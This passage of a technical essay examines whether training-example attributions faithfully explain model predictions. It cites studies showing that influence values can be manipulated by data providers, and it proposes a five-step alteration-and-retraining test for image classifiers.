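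The failed deletions matter more for explanation. They concern an average over 300 questions, which should be easier to shift predictably than one answer. Similar examples in the other 97.5 percent of the data may have compensated for the deleted ones. But someone who shows a user the top examples from such a ranking and says "the model abstained because of these" is making the claim that the deletions tested.

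### When somebody gains from the values

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to distort the result. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that an adversary can systematically tamper with influence values. The demonstrations used logistic regression on ResNet image features and on standard fairness datasets. People have a motive to tamper when the values determine what a data provider earns or whether a model looks fair.

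*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, May 2026) extends the problem to training shared by several organisations. Ten participants jointly trained an image classifier without exchanging their data, and the one with the lowest attribution value tried to raise its value. Across three datasets and three types of network, it moved from tenth place to between second and seventh. This worked with both Shapley-style values and leave-one-out effects. A standard defence that filters out unusual contributions identified the manipulator in at most 2 percent of rounds.

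The classifier's accuracy changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points, although Gao and colleagues stress that it stayed about the same. Where it rose by 7, the participant may have earned part of its higher value. If the model gets worse without a participant, that participant's leave-one-out value is correct, even if the participant engineered the dependence. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the first claim and still be manipulated. The study's values are for whole participants, so it doesn't show how easily someone could push a chosen photograph to the top of an explanation, but a list used as evidence in a dispute needs more checking than one a developer uses for debugging.

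### Behaviour near the test point

Researchers have studied the second claim least. For feature attribution, they routinely test it by changing the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and watching the output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) extends this description to example-based explanations, but a list of photographs doesn't mark any part of the input, so it isn't obvious what to change.

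*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more general principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs. The observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without an explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. The explanation is faithful to the extent that it improves the predictions. The paper applies this test to language models' explanations of their own answers, but the same procedure could also be used with training examples.

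Existing experiments on training examples do not quite test whether the selected examples faithfully explain a prediction. Sarvmaili and colleagues altered photographs slightly and recorded whether the original stayed on the list, but not how the network's output changed. Participants who drew a decision boundary from DIVINE's examples were predicting a model's behaviour, but for a whole two-dimensional dataset rather than for a single prediction. Kernel machines that imitate a network, such as those of Engel and colleagues, use the entire training set rather than a short list.

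A direct test could alter the test point and each selected example in the same way, then check whether the model's output changes by the same amount. In the small deer classifier, lowering the feature by 0.5 at the test point, $x = 2$, reduces the probability of "deer" by 0.063. The same change reduces it by 0.028 at the training deer with $x = 3$, and by 0.122 at the deer with $x = 0$. The copy of the test point with the wrong label, "antelope", gives exactly the same reduction as the test point, because the trained model doesn't use labels to make predictions. Yet that copy is an opposing example. So even in a model with one parameter, the example that best matches the model's local behaviour can differ from the one that contributed most to the prediction.

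For a deep network, the full test would go as follows:

1. Choose 200 test points, including errors and borderline cases.
2. For each, take the top ten examples from a removal-based method such as MAGIC, from the cosine similarity of gradients, and from HD-Explain. As controls, take ten pixel neighbours, ten neighbours by last-layer features, and ten random examples with the predicted label.
3. Apply the same alterations to the test point and to the examples, such as covering a person, blurring the background or changing the brightness. Record how the margin changes each time.
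4. Predict the test point's response to each alteration from the average response of the ten examples, and compare the errors of the six lists.
5. Retrain without each list, using five seeds, and repeat the alterations at the test point.

A network labelled a photograph of a fish "dog", apparently because there were people in it. If the selected photographs describe the network's local behaviour, covering the people should lower the output for "dog" both in those photographs and in the test photograph. If the selected photographs also taught the network this association, covering the people should have less effect after the network is retrained without those photographs. A list that beats the controls in the fourth step but not in the fifth describes the model's behaviour without explaining where it came from. The reverse result would suggest that the list identifies a cause of the behaviour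 but doesn't help a reader predict what the model will do next.

The last step requires 6,000 training runs. A small CIFAR-10 network takes three to five minutes to train, so the runs would take 300 to 500 hours on one GPU, which is feasible for a research group. The first four steps need no retraining beyond what the removal-based method requires. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either part of this test for any of the three kinds of method.
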